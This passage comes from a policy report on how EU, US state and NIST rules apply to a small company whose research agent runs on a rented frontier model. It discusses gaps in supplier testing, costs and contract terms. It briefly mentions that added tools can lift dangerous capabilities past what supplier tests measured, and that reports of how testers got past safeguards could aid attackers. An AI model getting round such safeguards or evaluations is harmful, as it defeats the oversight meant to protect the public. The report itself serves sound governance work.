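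With 30 employees, Halvern would qualify for some relief if its system became high-risk. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for technical documentation and a simpler quality management system, but they must meet the same safety requirements.

Different regulators supervise Halvern and a supplier with a competing product. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker. Anthropic's Claude Science appears to be such a system. A national authority would supervise Halvern's agent, even if both products ran on the same model. The AI Office can examine the model and the product together, while the national authority would see mainly the part Halvern built.

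### State laws aimed at the largest developers

Three US state measures on frontier AI would barely affect Halvern. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. Halvern's own 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations are about 1/830,000 of that threshold, so renting and adjusting a frontier model doesn't make it a frontier developer.

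SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Halvern would need almost $17 million in revenue per employee to reach that figure. If a large AI company bought Halvern, as SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, the group's revenue would count towards the threshold, but Halvern would still not have trained a frontier model.

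New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also ties its main duties to training compute or revenue, so those duties would not apply to a company of Halvern's size either.

| Measure | What triggers the main duties | Would they reach Halvern? |
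|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also need revenue above $500 million | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar compute and revenue thresholds | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute or revenue | No |

As a customer, Halvern may still benefit from California's requirement that large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Annex XII doesn't list this information. But these assessments concern catastrophes such as mass deaths, so Halvern can't learn from them how often the model reads an empty cell as a zero.

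Such thresholds exempt small companies and apply only to the few developers whose models could do the most damage. They also mean that no specific safety duty covers a composed agent, however powerful its tools are. Other American laws fill part of this gap. For example, if Halvern sold the agent for diagnosis, federal rules on medical devices could apply, and health privacy law would apply if it handled patient records for a hospital.

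### NIST's work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, writes voluntary standards and guidance. In January 2026 it asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. In February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has proposed a project on identifying software agents and authorising what they do.

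Identifying individual agent runs is a practical problem for Halvern. If fifty runs query a hospital's database with one shared key, the hospital can't tell from the log which run opened a particular patient's record. If each run had its own identity, the hospital could trace that run's access, limit it to one dataset and cancel it without stopping the other runs.

Customers such as hospitals could also require Halvern to meet voluntary standards like these as a condition of purchase. The standards would help control access and limit the damage from malicious text, but an agent with the correct permissions can still choose the wrong statistical test.

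### What the supplier's tests leave out

A supplier tests its model in its own harness with tools it has chosen, and can't know that Halvern will add a model that ranks drug targets. Suppose a task has three steps, which the supplier's version completes with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 25%. If the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds about 20% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.25). Halvern's specialised tool raises the success rate of the last step to 90%, and of the whole task to about 73%. The base model hasn't changed, but the supplier's result now badly understates what the agent can do.

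Halvern's customers pay for the improvement that tools bring on useful tasks. But if tools also make the agent better at a dangerous task, such as planning work on a harmful virus, the supplier may have judged the model safe on evidence that doesn't apply to the agent. Tools can also make an agent worse, as the faulty skills in OpenScientist did.

The EU AI Act covers part of this problem. Providers of models with systemic risk have to consider autonomous and agentic use in their risk management, and their safeguards may still work inside a builder's product. For example, Anthropic's classifiers check material from connectors. But a general test of tool use can't cover every database and instrument that customers might connect. The Act requires an assessment of the assembled system only if it is high-risk, so Halvern's research agent could reach the market without one.

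The case for testing the whole agent is strong because many of the failures in earlier sections came from how the parts interacted. GPT-OSS-120B worked fairly well with one harness and barely worked with another, and no test of the model alone would have predicted both results. Halvern is also the only company in the chain that has all the parts together and knows what its customers want.

### The burden on a small builder

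Small builders have good reasons to object to a general testing duty. If a hundred of them rent the same model and each repeats the supplier's safety tests, they spend a lot of money to learn the same thing. Halvern may not have the specialists to test for biological misuse, and sharing the necessary test questions with many small companies would be unwise. Large suppliers could also absorb the cost more easily, which would give them an advantage over independent competitors.

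Halvern can avoid most of the duplication by testing only what it added. It could run 50 tasks five times with its specialised tools and five times without them, or 500 runs in total. At about $9 a run, roughly what ResearchArena's papers cost, this comes to $4,500. Repeating the test after twelve supplier updates a year would cost $54,000, or 0.9% of Halvern's revenue, before paying experts to write the tasks and check the answers. Halvern could reduce this cost by running a short test after routine updates and the full test only when there is a new model or a new kind of tool.

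This comparison measures ordinary performance. To test for dangerous capabilities, Halvern could give the supplier or a government institute temporary access to the assembled agent, so that people with the right expertise and security run the test. A legal duty to arrange this would be reasonable for tools that could help someone cause serious harm, but excessive for an agent that only makes charts from public data.

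### Sharing results and duties

Builders and suppliers could share much more than the law now requires. The Act lets the AI Office publish free, voluntary contract terms for companies that supply parts of high-risk systems. Halvern could use similar terms now, even though its agent is not high-risk. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models. If such a repository included test results, builders could consult them there instead of each asking the supplier.

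A useful agreement between Halvern and its supplier would cover:

- the supplier's test results for the exact snapshot, with the harness and tools it used
- known failure modes, including those that other customers have reported
- Halvern's list of added tools, so that the supplier can say which ones its tests covered
- who tests the assembled agent for dangerous capabilities, and who pays
- which changes to the model, harness or tools require a new test
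- how quickly each side must report a serious failure to the other

Suppliers will hesitate to share everything, because a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard could help an attacker, and failure reports may reveal another customer's research. They can often give the score, the number of runs and the type of failure without releasing the prompts. Halvern also has secrets, and might describe what a tool does without sharing its code.

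The supplier's shared test results are useful only while the configuration stays close to the one it tested. If the supplier tested a model with web search and Halvern connects it to laboratory equipment, the old result is a starting point for Halvern's own test, and the contract should state that it doesn't certify the new agent.
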